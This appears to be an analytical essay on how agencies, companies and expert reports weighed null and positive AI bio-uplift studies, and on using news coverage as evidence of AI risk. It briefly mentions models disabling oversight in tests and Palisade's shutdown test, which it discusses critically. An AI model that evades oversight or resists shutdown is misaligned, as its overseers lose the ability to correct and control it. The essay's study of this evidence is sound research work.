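NTIA's section *Public Safety* states flatly that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on weapons tasks over what is already on the internet. The only uplift experiment cited on this question in the surrounding passages is RAND's final report, which tested two unnamed chatbots with twelve small teams and so could not support a claim about every existing model. The footnote to NTIA's statement offers a possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and cites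 no supporting study.

A few paragraphs earlier in the same section, NTIA had cited RAND for a much more careful claim, that the extra danger from open models "remains unclear". It also warned that earlier tests might not cover all the available models.

NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions on open models at that time, or to rule them out in the future. The agency proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one. It noted that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and suggested watching the best closed models to anticipate what open ones would soon be able to do. This approach treats a null result as a finding that may become outdated, which is how null results on AI ought to be used.

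The plan was weak because it depended on continued monitoring, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks. Without new tests, a temporary "no" can become permanent by default, and OpenAI raised its own risk rating, for the o1 model, only two months after the report.

### How the international report weighed the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts, came out in February 2026. Its section on biological risk mentions the null results and gives three sound reasons to discount them. Earlier uplift studies found no effect or small effects that were generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants, the participants may not have resembled real attackers, and the models tested quickly became outdated.

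The experts applied less scrutiny to a trial that found an effect. Citing Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4, they describe it as a "real-world uplift study" in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help. Anthropic's trial had smaller groups than OpenAI's 2024 trial and, like OpenAI's, tested only what people could write down. Later in the section, the experts say that larger studies are needed to confirm such findings. A reader who stopped at the first passage would think the alarming trial was much stronger than the reassuring ones, when its main advantage was a newer model.

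The report also noted that an industry body had helped to fund another study of novices, whose results were not yet published. This was almost certainly Active Site's trial, the largest reassuring study on the subject. Its null result appeared on 18 February, too late for the year's main official summary.

On other dangers, the experts gave null results more space. They cited American and Danish research that found no link between AI and overall employment alongside studies that found losses among young workers. When they described models disabling oversight in tests, they mentioned that the researchers had told a model to pursue its goal "at all costs". They also wrote that current systems did not consistently show such abilities in ordinary use.

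Some of that balance was missing from the publicity. The highlight on biology in AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that companies added safeguards after tests "could not rule out" that their models might help novices develop weapons. The release does not mention that most of the earlier trials had found little or no effect. RAND's press release exaggerated a reassuring result and this one left such results out, so publicity can distort findings in either direction.

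### Safeguards without proof

The companies' decisions in 2025 may at first seem to ignore null results. Anthropic tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI then did the same for ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5, calling this a precaution in the absence of "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

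In early 2024 RAND and OpenAI asked whether there was evidence of uplift. By 2025 the companies were instead asking whether they could rule it out, and none of the null results was precise enough for that. A company could therefore have accepted every null result on record and still tightened its safeguards.

METR's author also gives a practical reason not to wait for trials. Companies could take reassurance from written tests when models scored worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. Trials take many months, and filters that block dangerous requests also take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find danger would not have its defences ready when it needed them. Filters also improve with use, since developers can learn which harmless scientific questions they are blocking by mistake.

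Those mistakes are the main drawback of acting early, and they affect biologists doing legitimate work. Whether acting early is still worthwhile depends on how much the safeguards reduce the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if companies also made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. But these figures are opinions rather than measurements, and the scenario assumes a far more helpful AI than the one Active Site tested.

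Governments also had alarming results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM. The almost fivefold increase was in written protocols, so, like the result of Zhang and colleagues, it does not contradict a trial in which novices had to do the work by hand. Officials with both kinds of evidence had good reason to think the null result covered only part of the problem.

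On biology, officials and companies mostly weighed the null results. The clearest lapse was NTIA's sentence, which overstated one of them. The international report's more favorable treatment of Anthropic's trial is a smaller sign of the opposite error. Neither error appears to come from newspaper coverage, since both documents cited the studies directly.

### Using news as evidence of risk

Allaham and colleagues propose that risk assessors and policymakers use news coverage as a supplementary source on the dangers of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) argue the same in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, using articles from 27 countries.

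There are good reasons to take press reports of AI harms seriously. Companies that assess their own products may concentrate on the problems that are easiest to fix, and experts, who mostly live in rich countries, may not foresee harms elsewhere. Reporters are independent of the companies and have uncovered harms that official assessments missed, such as the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of an algorithm.

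The press selects what it covers, and the proposal would carry that selection into policy. The researchers also kept only articles that reported a negative effect, which in the six-country study removed 41% of the 20,935 articles that described any effect of AI. That filter is reasonable for compiling a list of harms but not for judging how large they are.

Allaham and colleagues warn assessors to allow for differences between countries and between political camps. In their sample, 44.6% of articles from South Africa concerned social, economic or environmental harm, compared with 25.1% of those from Israel. Among right-leaning American outlets, 43.1% of articles concerned malicious use, a larger share than in any other political group. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones did, but they often meant bias against conservatives. If a regulator ranked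 dangers by these shares, the ranking would depend partly on which outlets were in the sample.

They do not discuss correcting for the direction of results. An assessor who counted articles would have raised the estimated danger after RAND's interim report and barely lowered it after the final report.

Public databases of AI incidents, including the OECD's, rely on news reports, as Allaham and colleagues point out. The OECD's monitor has an entry for Palisade's first shutdown test, but no natural place for Google DeepMind's reanalysis, which described neither an incident nor a hazard. The database could attach later studies to the original entry, whatever they found, so that an official who looks up the shutdown test would also see DeepMind's simpler explanation. Assessors would then use news reports to identify possible dangers and research to judge how large each one is.
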